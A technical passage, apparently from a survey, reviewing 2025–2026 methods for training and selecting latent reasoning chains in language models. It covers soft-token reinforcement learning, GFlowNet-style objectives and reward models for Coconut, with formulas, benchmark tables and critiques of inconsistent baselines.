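In *LEPO*, a 2026 paper from a group mostly at the Chinese company Tencent, the sampled mixture serves as a soft label, so no density is necessary. If $w_{t,k}$ is the random weight of token $k$ at step $t$ and $\hat{A}$ is the advantage of the attempt, the objective for the latent steps is

$$\hat{A} \sum_t \sum_k w_{t,k} \log p_{t,k}$$

When one token has all the weight, this is the ordinary policy gradient. Otherwise, every token receives credit in proportion to its weight. Suppose the model's probabilities are 0.6 for "subtract", 0.3 for "add" and 0.1 for "divide", and the sampled weights are 0.306, 0.690 and 0.004. The gradient on each logit is the advantage multiplied by the difference between the weight and the probability, which is −0.294 for "subtract", +0.390 for "add" and −0.096 for "divide". If the attempt succeeds, "add" becomes more likely and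 the other two become less likely. There is no ratio to keep stable, but each update needs fresh attempts.

Jain and Rappazzo (2025) took a similar approach in *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*. They drew several tokens, averaged their embeddings and computed the loss from the tokens' log-probabilities. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, this improved results by 5% to 35% on seven of ten reasoning tasks. It also matched the accuracy of ordinary training with half as many attempts per question.

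LEPO uses mixtures only for the first 32 or 64 steps and then writes ordinary text. On six mathematics benchmarks, it improved on GRPO for all three models:

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, LEPO | Coverage at 32, GRPO | Coverage at 32, LEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.51% | 45.30% | 67.56% | 69.54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.59% | 36.06% | 62.73% | 64.43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.73% | 29.80% | 58.20% | 60.92% |

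The average gains in the table are 1.8 points in accuracy and 2.1 in coverage, though the paper's text gives 1.95 for coverage. The number of latent steps and the Gumbel temperature came from a search on MATH-500, one of the six tests, so the results slightly favour LEPO. On Llama 3B, LEPO beat CODI by 76.6% to 70.0% on GSM8K when both were trained on the MATH problems.

### Why exploration leaves familiar territory

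A pretrained model can continue from the embeddings of real tokens. Fine-tuning can train it to continue from some mixtures of them, but many others remain unfamiliar. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) argues that random noise pushes chains into unfamiliar mixtures, from which they often never produce a stop marker. The problem can compound, because an unfamiliar input gives a less sensible next-token distribution, and the model builds its next mixture from that distribution. Sampling an ordinary token would return the input to a real embedding.

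Latent-GRPO starts with Latent-SFT, a model that has already learned through supervised training to reason in short chains of token mixtures. It makes three changes to SofT-GRPO. The first is to leave out of each group any attempt that reaches the length limit, so that these attempts have no effect on training. Suppose a group of eight has two right answers, three wrong answers and three attempts that reach the limit. With all eight included, the advantages are +1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the other six. Without the three that reach the limit, they are +1.22 for the right answers and −0.82 for the wrong ones.

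The most important change is to the direction of updates. In SofT-GRPO, the gradient on each token's log-probability is proportional to $\hat{A}(1 - e^{-\epsilon_i})$. When the noise $\epsilon_i$ is negative, which happens 37% of the time, a successful attempt makes that token less likely. The REINFORCE formula requires this, although *Latent-GRPO* treats it as an error. If an attempt succeeds after noise has reduced the weight of "divide", that is some evidence that "divide" deserved less weight.

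The fix adds a constant to every noise value in the update to make them all positive. Adding a constant doesn't change a softmax's output, so the mixtures stay the same, apart from the effect of a clipping rule on about 6% of the noise values. The update then pushes up every token in a successful mixture, most strongly those with the most favourable noise. The result is no longer a true likelihood, as the paper acknowledges, but training collapsed without the fix. The biased version may work better because an unbiased gradient can be too noisy to learn from.

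The remaining change is that only the correct attempt with the highest average log-likelihood trains the first step. All the attempts at a question start from the same prompt, so if "subtract" and "multiply" both open correct solutions, training on every correct attempt would raise the weight of both, and the first mixture would become a blend that may not lead to either solution. The conflict mostly disappears after the first step because the attempts then have different histories. Ordinary sampling avoids this problem because it always chooses one token.

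The paper reports results on four easier benchmarks with Llama 3.2 1B and four harder ones with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The latent models ran without noise.

| Method | Easier tests | Steps | Harder tests | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, fine-tuned | 52.70% | 63 | 29.91% | 4,798 |
| Written reasoning, GRPO | 57.98% | 94 | 37.45% | 5,466 |
| Latent-SFT | 50.46% | 20 | 26.95% | 1,309 |
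| Latent-SFT, SofT-GRPO | 50.73% | 20 | 24.38% | 1,491 |
| Latent-SFT, Latent-GRPO | 58.32% | 21 | 41.72% | 1,649 |

Latent-GRPO raised the starting model's accuracy by 7.86 points on the easier tests and 14.77 on the harder ones. On the harder tests, it beat GRPO with written reasoning by 4.27 points. Its chains were three to four times shorter than GRPO's. The other methods in this section save far fewer steps, except for SofT-GRPO on Llama 3B.

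Latent-GRPO needed added Gumbel noise again to explore at test time. The noise lowered accuracy on single AIME attempts, but coverage with 64 samples reached 50.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 23.3% and 30.0% for GRPO. The GRPO figures look low, since in the tests for *LEPO*, GRPO covered 33.3% of AIME 2024 with half as many attempts, using a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size. Latent-GRPO's lead may be partly due to a baseline that explored unusually little.

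### Changing the randomness at each step

Luo and colleagues keep LEPO's objective but vary the Gumbel temperature. In their method, DLaR, the temperature at latent step $t$ and training step $s$ is

$$\tau_t = \tau_{\text{base}}(s)\,(1 + 0.5\,u_t), \qquad u_t = 0.7\,(1 - p_{\max}) + 0.3\,\frac{H_t}{\log |V|}$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the top token, $H_t$ is the entropy and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Less certain steps get a higher temperature. The base temperature falls steadily during training from 0.35 to 0.02, at which point the mixtures are practically single tokens.

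On four mathematics benchmarks, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 27.9% accuracy and 50.6% coverage with eight samples after DLaR, compared with 21.5% and 46.8% after GRPO. Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 46.8% and 68.2% after DLaR, compared with 40.7% and 63.3% after GRPO. DLaR training took about 9% longer than GRPO, and the two methods produced solutions of about the same length.

DLaR beat LEPO by 2.5 points in accuracy on Qwen, but the entire lead came from four questions on AMC 2023. Both methods averaged 49.9% on the other three benchmarks. DLaR's lead in coverage was more robust, at 2.6 points on those three.

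Luo and colleagues credit both parts of the method. Llama's accuracy fell from 27.9% to 22.8% when they removed the adjustment for uncertainty, and to 21.1% when they removed the gradual decay. It is hard to see why the uncertainty adjustment would matter so much, because they report that the trained Llama model's average confidence stayed above 0.97 at every latent step, and at 0.97 the formula raises the temperature by little more than 1%. Even two equally likely tokens would raise it by only about 18%. Some of the drop may be due to variation between training runs.

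### Disagreements between baselines

Several of these papers use one another's methods as baselines. The table shows how many percentage points each method's average was above or below the average for training with ordinary tokens. Luo and colleagues measured coverage with eight samples, and the others used 32. The first row covers only MATH-500.

| Method | Tested by | Models | Accuracy | Coverage |
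|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tokens, Gaussian noise | Butt and colleagues | Llama 3B, trained on MATH | −4.6 | +3.5 |
| Soft tokens, Gaussian noise | *LEPO* | Average of three | −1.7 | −5.4 |
| Soft tokens, Gaussian noise | Luo and colleagues | Llama 1B | −1.7 | −1.0 |
| Soft tokens, Gaussian noise | Luo and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B | +1.6 | +3.0 |
| SofT-GRPO | Zheng and colleagues | Average of three | +0.1 | +2.2 |
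| SofT-GRPO | Luo and colleagues | Llama 1B | +0.3 | −2.1 |
| SofT-GRPO | Luo and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B | +2.9 | +1.4 |
| LEPO | *LEPO* | Average of three | +1.8 | +2.1 |
| LEPO | Luo and colleagues | Llama 1B | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| LEPO | Luo and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B | +3.6 | +3.5 |

(For LEPO on Llama 1B, Luo and colleagues print an average accuracy of 23.0%, but the four separate scores average 22.0%, which the table uses.)

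Each method improved coverage in its inventors' tests but reduced it in at least one test by other researchers. For soft tokens, differences in how the models ran at test time probably explain much of the conflict. Butt and colleagues got their high coverage by sampling ordinary tokens at temperature 1. When the same Llama models reasoned in noisy soft tokens, coverage on GSM8K was between 94% and 96%. The soft-token baseline for Llama 3B in *LEPO* had 93.0% coverage, which suggests that it also ran on noisy soft tokens rather than in the setting where the method works best.

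The starting model also matters. SofT-GRPO worked for Zheng and colleagues, who trained models that already reasoned well in ordinary tokens and used mixtures close to single tokens. *Latent-GRPO* reports the only trial on heavily compressed chains, using a model whose reasoning depends on real mixtures. That model gained 0.27 points on the easier tests and lost 2.57 on the harder ones.

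## Training hidden-state reasoning to explore

Reinforcement learning can adjust the probabilities of a random mixture of tokens, but a hidden state fed straight back into the model has no probabilities to adjust. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* therefore computes the policy ratio only for the words around its latent steps. Four other methods from 2026 train the latent steps themselves. SLPO and ATP-Latent use reinforcement learning and assign a likelihood to each latent step. Latent Thought Flow and SubLat borrow from a family of models that sample solutions in proportion to their reward, to keep several good ones. All four report better results than their starting points or baselines, but none has shown that proportional sampling preserves more distinct correct solutions than reinforcement learning does.

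### A stand-in likelihood for dropout

SLPO, short for Surrogate Latent Policy Optimization, works on existing Coconut and CODI models. It generates varied attempts with dropout at a rate of 0.1, which gives no formula for how likely each attempt was, so You and colleagues estimate one. For every thought $h_t$ in a finished attempt, the program returns to the thoughts before it and runs the model $K = 4$ more times with new dropout masks. This produces four alternative versions of the thought, $z^{(1)}$ to $z^{(4)}$, whose average and spread define a Gaussian:

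$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} z^{(k)}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{k} \|z^{(k)} - \mu_t\|^2 + \epsilon$$

$$\log \tilde{\pi}(h_t) = -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2) - \frac{\|h_t - \mu_t\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

This Gaussian is the surrogate policy. Suppose the four versions of one coordinate are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the value recorded in the attempt was 0.7. The mean is 0.5, the variance is 0.05, and the distance term is −0.4. Training moves the mean towards 0.7 if the attempt did better than the others, and away from 0.7 if it did worse. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the likelihood finite when all four versions match the recorded thought.

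An attempt's score is the sum of the surrogate terms, the log-probabilities of the answer tokens, and the log-probability of stopping where it did. SLPO multiplies this score by the attempt's advantage within a group of eight attempts. It draws new attempts for every update, so it needs no policy ratio or clipping. The extra passes take about a quarter of each training step and are not needed when the finished model answers questions.

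A small added network outputs the stopping probability. Before reinforcement learning, the program cuts each sampled chain at every length from 3 to 12 thoughts and checks the answer at each cut. The network then learns to stop at lengths that give a correct answer.

### How the surrogate can mislead training

The Gaussian surrogate has only one peak and uses the same spread for every coordinate, whereas dropout moves thoughts more in some directions than others. With only four passes, the estimated variance is on average 25% too small.

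You and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. If $g$ is the true gradient of the expected reward, $\tilde{g}$ the surrogate's gradient and $A$ the advantage, then

$$\|\tilde{g} - g\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}\;\varepsilon_{\text{score}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{score}}$ measures how far the gradient of the surrogate log-likelihood differs from that of the true one. A small enough update still raises the expected reward if $\tilde{g}$ is longer than the error.

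The bound assumes that the true likelihood exists and is differentiable. Dropout doesn't strictly satisfy this, because a network has a finite number of masks and so can produce only finitely many thoughts. Changing the weights moves all of them, so an old thought then has zero probability, just as it does in a deterministic chain. The proof therefore applies to a slightly blurred version of dropout. You and colleagues do not measure the error this introduces for their models, so support for SLPO has to come from its results.

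### Gains in coverage from SLPO

The table gives GSM8K results in per cent, before and after SLPO. Accuracy is measured on one attempt without dropout, and coverage over several attempts with dropout.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage at 8 | Coverage at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 34.1 → 35.6 | 45.8 → 49.1 | 49.1 → 51.6 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.3 → 42.8 | 52.1 → 54.1 | 54.4 → 56.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 21.2 → 22.4 | 24.6 → 30.5 | 38.1 → 41.9 |
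| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 55.2 → 55.3 | 63.9 → 65.1 | 67.5 → 70.3 |

Coverage also rose for all four models on GSM8K-Hard and MultiArith. The largest gain, 12.1 points with eight attempts, was for the Llama version of Coconut on MultiArith.

That model may have gained so much because dropout was harming it. When attempts are independent, each adds less to average coverage than the one before. On GSM8K, the untrained model gained 13.5 points between 8 and 16 attempts, so each of its first eight attempts must have added at least about 1.7 points. This means a single attempt with dropout was right at most about 13% of the time, compared with 21.2% without dropout. The dropout rate of 0.1 is well above the 0.01 to 0.03 that earlier work recommended for Llama models. SLPO may therefore have taught this model to tolerate the noise as well as to explore.

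The added stopping network also complicates the comparison because it raises the maximum number of thoughts from six to twelve. The GPT-2 version of CODI averaged 11.8 thoughts on GSM8K. Chains tended to be longer on harder questions, but the correlation between difficulty and length was only 0.26 on test problems.

You et al. found that consecutive thoughts became more different from each other after training, while the whole chain spread over fewer independent directions. They calculated both measures on the average chain from 16 attempts at each question, so the measures can't show whether the attempts became more or less varied.

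SLPO also works on soft tokens, where it can be compared with ordinary GRPO. On GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B, it had slightly higher accuracy than GRPO (46.7% against 45.6%) but lower coverage with 32 samples (82.0% against 87.6%).

### Latent models that barely respond to training

Adding Gaussian noise to the thoughts gives an exact likelihood, but reinforcement learning with this noise helps some models more than others. *Beyond Imitation* (Zheng and Lee, 2026) tested it on Coconut and on SIM-CoT, which extends Coconut by training a second model to recover the written steps from the thoughts. Coconut improved considerably once the noise was set to a suitable level. SIM-CoT, which started out more accurate, showed no stable benefit.

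Zheng and Lee suggest that SIM-CoT's extra supervision makes the space of thoughts too sharp, so that small disturbances push a thought out of the region the model can use. When they trained Coconut first and added SIM-CoT's supervision afterwards, the model responded to reinforcement learning again. They inferred the sharpness from the training curves and did not measure it.

ATP-Latent is designed to smooth the latent space before exploration. Like CoLaR, it samples each thought from a Gaussian that the model predicts. A second language model is trained to turn each pair of thoughts back into a written step, and a penalty pulls the Gaussians towards a standard Gaussian, as in a variational autoencoder. The penalty is very weak. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in every coordinate, it totals only about 0.002, so most of the smoothing probably comes from training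 on randomly sampled thoughts.

The next table shows average accuracy over GSM8K, GSM8K-Hard, MultiArith and SVAMP, all with Llama 3.2 1B.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| CoLaR | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Coconut | 41.7% | 45.5% |
| Coconut, then SIM-CoT | 46.0% | 47.1% |
| ATP-Latent | 45.8% | 47.7% |

ATP-Latent had the highest final score, but plain Coconut gained twice as much from reinforcement learning. Removing ATP-Latent's variational part lowered its final average by only half a point. Smoothing may help a little, but these results don't show that it makes a model respond more strongly to exploration.

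### Rewarding reasoning that fits together

A right answer says little about which thoughts were useful. ATP-Latent therefore decodes the thoughts into equations and adds a coherence reward, the share of equations whose result is used in a later equation or in the answer. If the thoughts decode to 16 − 3 = 13, 13 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, and the answer is 18, coherence is 1. If the second equation instead reads 12 − 4 = 8, only the result of the last one is used, and coherence falls to one third. The full reward is

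$$R = (1 + 0.1\,R_{\text{coherence}})\,R_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

A right answer earns 1.6 if it is coherent and 1.5 if it has no coherence, while a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.5. The 0.1 bonus for coherence can still have a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group. When every attempt in a group is right, coherence alone determines which thoughts training favours.

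Zheng and Lee also trained a version using only coherence and format, with no reference answers. Its average accuracy rose from 45.8% to 46.7%. Even before any reinforcement learning, decoded thoughts were more coherent for right answers than for wrong ones.

After training, the model had higher coverage than the baselines and its own version before reinforcement learning at every number of attempts up to 64. Zheng and Lee decoded the thoughts from 64 runs per question and found that the model spread its attempts over more branches. This is the most direct evidence of wider exploration for either of the reinforcement learning methods. However, the branch frequencies measure how often the decoded steps differ, not how many of the different paths are correct.

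*Latent Thought Credit* *(2026)* scores a thought by the average reward of several answers generated from it, as LaDi-RL does, rather than by the thought's decoded content. It uses these averages to train the thoughts and each answer's own reward to train the answers. It also trains the model to reproduce the best-scoring thoughts.

Reinforcement learning can improve answers without improving the thoughts. *The Weight of Silence* altered a chess model's thoughts before and after reinforcement learning and found no evidence at either stage that the model relied on their specific content. Removing the thoughts reduced accuracy only slightly.

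### Sampling in proportion to reward

Reinforcement learning aims to maximize average reward, so its objective does not reward keeping a second-best solution. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) proposed generative flow networks (GFlowNets) for cases where variety matters, in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. Their main example was drug discovery, where a laboratory wants to test a batch of promising but different molecules.

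Suppose a question has two good lines of reasoning, A with a reward of 2 and B with a reward of 1. If a model chooses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, its average reward is $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$, which is highest when it always chooses A. A GFlowNet is trained to choose A two thirds of the time and B one third. At those rates, four attempts would include both lines of reasoning 79% of the time.

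Proportional sampling also leaves bad paths with some probability, because every reward has to be positive. A thousand wrong paths with a reward of 0.01 each would add 10 to the total reward of 3, and the model would choose a good path only 23% of the time. Raising every reward to the fourth power would practically eliminate the wrong paths, but would also make A sixteen times as likely as B.

GFlowNets treat probability like water running through a network. The flow into each intermediate state equals the flow out, and the flow into an end state equals its reward. In the example, a flow of 3 leaves the start and splits into 2 and 1. The model chooses each branch with probability proportional to its flow.

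### Subtrajectory balance

A network for language has too many states to add up all the flows, so training checks a condition on the paths that the model samples. *Trajectory balance* *(2022)* stated the condition for part of a path, and Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability*, developed it into a training method. For any stretch from state $s_i$ to state $s_j$,

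$$F(s_i)\,P_F(s_i \to \cdots \to s_j) = F(s_j)\,P_B(s_j \to \cdots \to s_i)$$

Here $F$ is the flow through a state, $P_F$ is the product of the model's probabilities for the forward steps along the stretch, and $P_B$ is the product of the probabilities of stepping back to each previous state. The loss is the square of the logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right.

In the two-path example, each end state has only one possible predecessor, so $P_B$ is 1. If the model chooses A with probability 0.9, the two sides for A are 2.7 and 2, and the loss is 0.09. For B they are 0.3 and 1, and the loss is 1.45. The error is much larger for B, and it pushes B's probability back up whenever the model samples B.

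Checking only complete paths gives noisy training signals because many random steps affect each one. Checking one step at a time is less noisy but relies on estimated flows that may be wrong. Madan and colleagues combine checks on stretches of every length, weighting a stretch of $n$ steps by $\lambda^n$, so small values of $\lambda$ emphasise short stretches. The loss needs no policy ratio, and its training paths can come from another sampler that covers the space well enough.

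*A theory of continuous generative flow networks* *(2023)* extended these conditions to continuous spaces. For hidden states, densities replace the probabilities:

$$\log F(s_i) + \sum_{t=i}^{j-1}\log p_F(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = \log F(s_j) + \sum_{t=i}^{j-1}\log p_B(s_t \mid s_{t+1})$$

### Latent Thought Flow

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, apply this condition to chains of varying length. At each step, the model either stops or draws another thought from a Gaussian that it predicts. With $T$ thoughts, the reward is

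$$R = \big(\text{correct} + \bar{p}\big)\,e^{-0.03\,T}$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and $\bar{p}$ is the typical probability that the model gives to each token of the reference answer. A right answer with $\bar{p} = 0.8$ earns 1.65 after three thoughts and 1.33 after ten. A wrong answer with $\bar{p} = 0.3$ earns 0.27 after three thoughts.

Because the model may stop at any state, the flow $F$ out of a state does not have to be estimated separately. Multiplying $F$ by the probability of stopping there must give the reward for stopping, so $F$ is that reward divided by the stopping probability. The backward step is also simple, because a state contains all the thoughts so far and removing the last one gives the only possible previous state.

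During training, the method samples 20 chains per question and gives more weight to stretches where the Gaussians have higher entropy. It also applies an ordinary loss to the answer and an extra loss that uses written solutions to keep early thoughts meaningful.

With Llama 3.2 1B, Latent Thought Flow solved 37.1% of GSM8K using 3.3 thoughts on average, compared with 34.6% and 3.7 thoughts for ReGuLaR. With Llama 3.1 8B, Latent Thought Flow solved 53.1% and ReGuLaR solved 50.1%. Sampling ten chains instead of one raised the smaller model's accuracy only to 38.7%. Zou and colleagues do not report coverage.

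They did compare different training objectives on the smaller model, averaging the results over three datasets.

| Objective | Accuracy | Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.5% | 12.3 |
| Balance on single steps | 56.0% | 7.3 |
| Balance on complete chains | 56.8% | 7.5 |
| Weighted subtrajectory balance | 59.7% | 1.9 |

The comparison with GRPO changes several things at once. The three balance methods keep the losses on reference answers and written solutions, whereas the GRPO version replaces the whole objective and drops both. Some of the 12-point gap may come from that missing supervision.

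There are also reasons to doubt that the finished model samples in proportion to reward. Proportional sampling requires the total reward over all possible thoughts to be finite, which the formula doesn't guarantee. The density also adds a lot of noise. If a thought has 2,048 coordinates, the width of this Llama model's hidden states, its log-density varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 32, while the log-rewards of the right and wrong answers in the example differ by only 1.8.

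### SubLat

SubLat always uses six thoughts, and only the last one helps generate the answer. Each thought is the previous one plus a predicted change and Gaussian noise. Zeng and Zhang address the noise in SubLat by dividing the log-densities by the number of coordinates, $d$.

SubLat assigns each thought a potential instead of a flow. The potential measures how much the thought helps with the answer. The model calculates the average log-likelihood of the reference answer's tokens given the question and the thought, then subtracts the same quantity calculated with a thought borrowed from another question. An easy answer is likely with either thought, so the subtraction removes most of the credit due to the question alone. The potential is this difference minus its value at the start of the chain. For example, if the log-likelihood is −0.5 with the model's own thought and −1.2 with the borrowed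 one, the difference is 0.7. If the difference was 0.2 at the start of the chain, the potential is 0.5. The final thought receives an extra point if it leads to the right answer.

The state in SubLat is just the current thought, so many earlier thoughts could have led to it. Zeng and Zhang therefore train a second Gaussian policy to predict backward steps. With potentials $\Phi$, the error for a stretch is

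$$\delta_{i:j} = \Phi_i - \Phi_j + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{t=i}^{j-1}\big[\log p_F(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, x) - \log p_B(h_t \mid h_{t+1}, x)\big]$$

Dividing by $d$ makes the loss manageable, but the training target no longer samples paths in proportion to their reward. When the error is zero, the ratio of forward to backward density is $e^{d(\Phi_j - \Phi_i)}$. In GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, a potential difference of 0.01 makes this ratio more than 2,000. A path with twice the reward of another would need $2^{768}$ times the density instead of twice. SubLat uses the mathematics of GFlowNets, but its target is much closer to reward maximisation.

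On GSM8K with GPT-2, SubLat's coverage rose from 28.5% with one attempt to 53.2% with 32. That figure fell to 44.0% without the balance loss and to 49.8% when the ordinary answer likelihood replaced the relative potential, so both parts help. But each attempt also samples the words of its answer at temperature 1, so some of the coverage may come from guesses. In SLPO's tests, an unmodified CODI model with dropout reached 54.4% coverage with only 16 attempts.

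In single-attempt tests on GSM8K, SubLat's accuracy was 28.2% with GPT-2, compared with 29.5% for CODI, and 34.1% with Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 50.1% for CODI. It did better on the ProsQA logic puzzles, solving 99.5% with Llama and 98.6% with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. With GPT-2, it solved 88.9%, below Coconut's 98.0%, but its coverage on puzzles requiring seven or eight steps reached about 90% with 32 attempts.

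The sampled chains began close together and moved apart at each step. On all five arithmetic test sets, the correct chains had higher potentials on average than the incorrect ones for the same question. But the potential can't be used to choose an answer for a new question, because calculating it requires the reference answer.

### Whether proportional sampling keeps more correct paths

The reported accuracies can't show which approach is better, because the papers report very different figures for the same baselines. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B. Each column is headed by a method and gives the figures from the paper that introduced it.

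| Model | SLPO | ATP-Latent | Latent Thought Flow | SubLat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 54.1% | 52.3% | 15.7% | 52.4% |
| Coconut | 21.2% | 35.6% | 20.5% | 33.2% |
| CODI | 55.2% | not tested | 13.3% | 50.1% |
| CoLaR | 26.6% | 25.7% | 26.6% | 25.5% |
| New method | 55.3% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 34.1% |

The SLPO figure is for CODI after SLPO training. The written-reasoning baseline for Latent Thought Flow is so low partly because it uses prompting, while the other papers train the model on written solutions. The 13.3% for CODI is harder to explain, since Shen and colleagues reported 55.6% with this backbone. Latent Thought Flow is the best model in its own comparison but scores well below the other groups' results for CODI.

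There is even less evidence about variety. Zou and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.024 for their thoughts, against 0.013 for CoLaR, and interpret this as broader reasoning. But the entropy of a continuous thought depends on its units, and a more random thought does not necessarily lead to a different correct solution. Removing entropy weighting from their model raised the entropy further, to 0.030, but lowered accuracy on the smaller backbone.

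GFlowNets produced more varied results than reinforcement learning in Bengio and colleagues' experiments on molecules, so the idea could still work for reasoning. One obstacle is that both latent versions draw each thought from a Gaussian, which has only one peak and so fits poorly when two correct solutions need very different first thoughts. A fair test would train the same model once with each objective, keep the reward and the other losses the same, and count the different correct solutions each version finds.

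## Choosing among sampled latent trajectories

A model can make many attempts at a question, but the user needs one answer. If the right answer appears once in 32 attempts and nothing distinguishes it, a random pick finds it only 3% of the time. A programmer can run candidate programs against tests, and a reinforcement learning system has an answer key, but most other uses have no such check. When noise is added to Coconut's hidden states, at least one attempt is right on many more questions, but selection methods have so far recovered only a small part of that gain.

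### The signals that latent trajectories lack

A text model produces the likelihood of each attempt as a by-product of sampling, and a separately trained verifier can estimate whether the attempt is correct. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) writes the score of a step-by-step verifier as a product:

$$V(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} V(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each factor is the probability that step $y_t$ is correct, given that all earlier steps are correct. A solution with steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.41, so it ranks below one with three steps rated 0.8, which scores 0.51.

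Coconut's sampled trajectories cannot be ranked by likelihood, because dropout does not provide one, or by existing verifiers, because they read only text. Wang and colleagues argue that only the model that produced a thought can interpret it, so they built their scorers from Coconut itself.

That restriction may be too strict. *TrajSelector* (2025) trains a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters to score another model's hidden states at the end of each written step, then selects the attempt with the best overall score. But those hidden states come from written reasoning, where each one follows a complete sentence or equation.

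### Reward models for Coconut

Wang and colleagues trained two scorers on GSM8K. A process reward model rates every thought, and an outcome reward model rates the finished chain. To label a thought, they restarted Coconut from that point ten times and checked the answers $a_j$ against the correct answer $a^*$:

$$y^{\text{hard}} = 1 \text{ if any } a_j = a^*, \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

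The process model learned to predict both labels. The table compares the scorers with majority voting and with choosing the answer that Coconut assigns the highest probability. All figures are percentages of the GSM8K test problems.

| Samples | Coverage | Most probable answer | Majority vote | Process model, hard labels | Process model, soft labels | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
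| 1 | 31.08 | 31.08 | 31.08 | 31.08 | 31.08 | 31.08 |
| 4 | 38.67 | 30.48 | 31.61 | 32.45 | 32.37 | 32.15 |
| 16 | 42.61 | 31.39 | 32.15 | 33.36 | 32.37 | 32.37 |
| 32 | 44.43 | 30.71 | 32.15 | 32.83 | 33.28 | 31.39 |

The best result, 33.36%, represents 30 more correct answers on the 1,319 questions than a single noisy attempt gives. This is about a fifth of the coverage gained by drawing 16 samples. Doubling the samples to 32 raised coverage again but not the best score. Wang and colleagues also tried ranking chains by their last, lowest, highest or average step score, and none did better than 33.36%.

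### Why voting fails

With 32 samples per question, the right answer appeared 9.84 times on average and the most common wrong answer 15.88 times. These averages include the 56% of questions for which no sample was right and no selection method could have helped. Voting failed on another 12% of questions, about 160, where the right answer appeared among the samples but did not win the vote.

More samples don't fix this. The vote converges on the answer the noisy model gives most often, which for those questions is usually wrong. Because dropout produces so few different answers, a mistake in the original chain tends to recur. Selecting by Coconut's own confidence works no better. Choosing its most probable answer from 32 samples gave 30.71% accuracy, slightly below that of a single sample.

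### What the reward models learned

Wang and colleagues tested the outcome model on 3,014 chains, of which 18.5% were correct. Its accuracy was 73.7%, lower than the 81.5% it would have achieved by labeling every chain incorrect. Only 39.1% of the chains it approved were correct. Similarly, only 41.6% of the thoughts the process model approved were correct.

The outcome model still approved 76% of the correct chains and rejected 73% of the incorrect ones. If those rates held for two attempts at the same question, one right and one wrong, it would choose the right one about 75% of the time. The actual rate appears to be lower, based on a rough calculation from the published results. With two samples, exactly one is right on $2 \times (35.10 - 31.08)$, or about 8%, of the questions. The outcome model's accuracy with two samples was 31.61%, so it chose correctly on about 57% of those questions,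 compared with 50% for a random choice.

The most likely explanation is that the model learned to recognise easy questions. This helps it sort chains from different questions, but not choose among attempts at the same question, because it raises all their scores alike. The training data made this more likely, because Wang and colleagues removed attempts with duplicate answers. That left an average of 1.32 attempts per training problem, so at least 68% of the problems contributed only one. The hard labels were also lenient, because a thought had a 65% chance of counting as correct even if each completion from it had only a 10% chance of succeeding.

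### Correct and incorrect thoughts in the same region

Wang and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the thoughts. They measured how evenly the thoughts use their 768 dimensions and found almost the same score for correct thoughts (0.0134) as for incorrect ones (0.0130). Sparsity, which is high when a few coordinates account for most of a vector's magnitude, was 0.21 for correct thoughts and 0.22 for incorrect ones. Correct and incorrect thoughts were completely intermixed in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, where the only two clusters separated the first thought of each pair from the second.

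The paths from thought to thought also did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect chains in how sharply they turned, how similar neighbouring thoughts were, or how directly they moved from start to finish. Correct chains were slightly more spread out, by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference grew to 1.14 standard deviations among chains where the process model had judged every step correctly, but selecting chains this way favours those that are easy to tell apart.

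Coconut's training could explain the overlap. The loss applies only to text, so nothing trains the model to separate correct thoughts from incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues suggest adding contrastive training, which would reward that separation.

However, these tests combine thoughts from all the questions. Correct thoughts about different problems need not be close together, and a selector only has to separate attempts at the same problem. Averages over all 768 dimensions may also hide a difference in a few of them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* found that a thought's influence on the answer is often concentrated in a small number of directions.

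Some answers are also still correct when noise replaces every thought (coverage is 12.59% in five attempts), and the thoughts behind those answers contain no reasoning to judge. But most of Coconut's correct arithmetic answers depend on the thoughts, since the noise cut the average accuracy of a single attempt from 31% to about 6%. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports a similar drop, from 35.7% to 7.7%, from removing Coconut's thoughts altogether.

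### LatentRM

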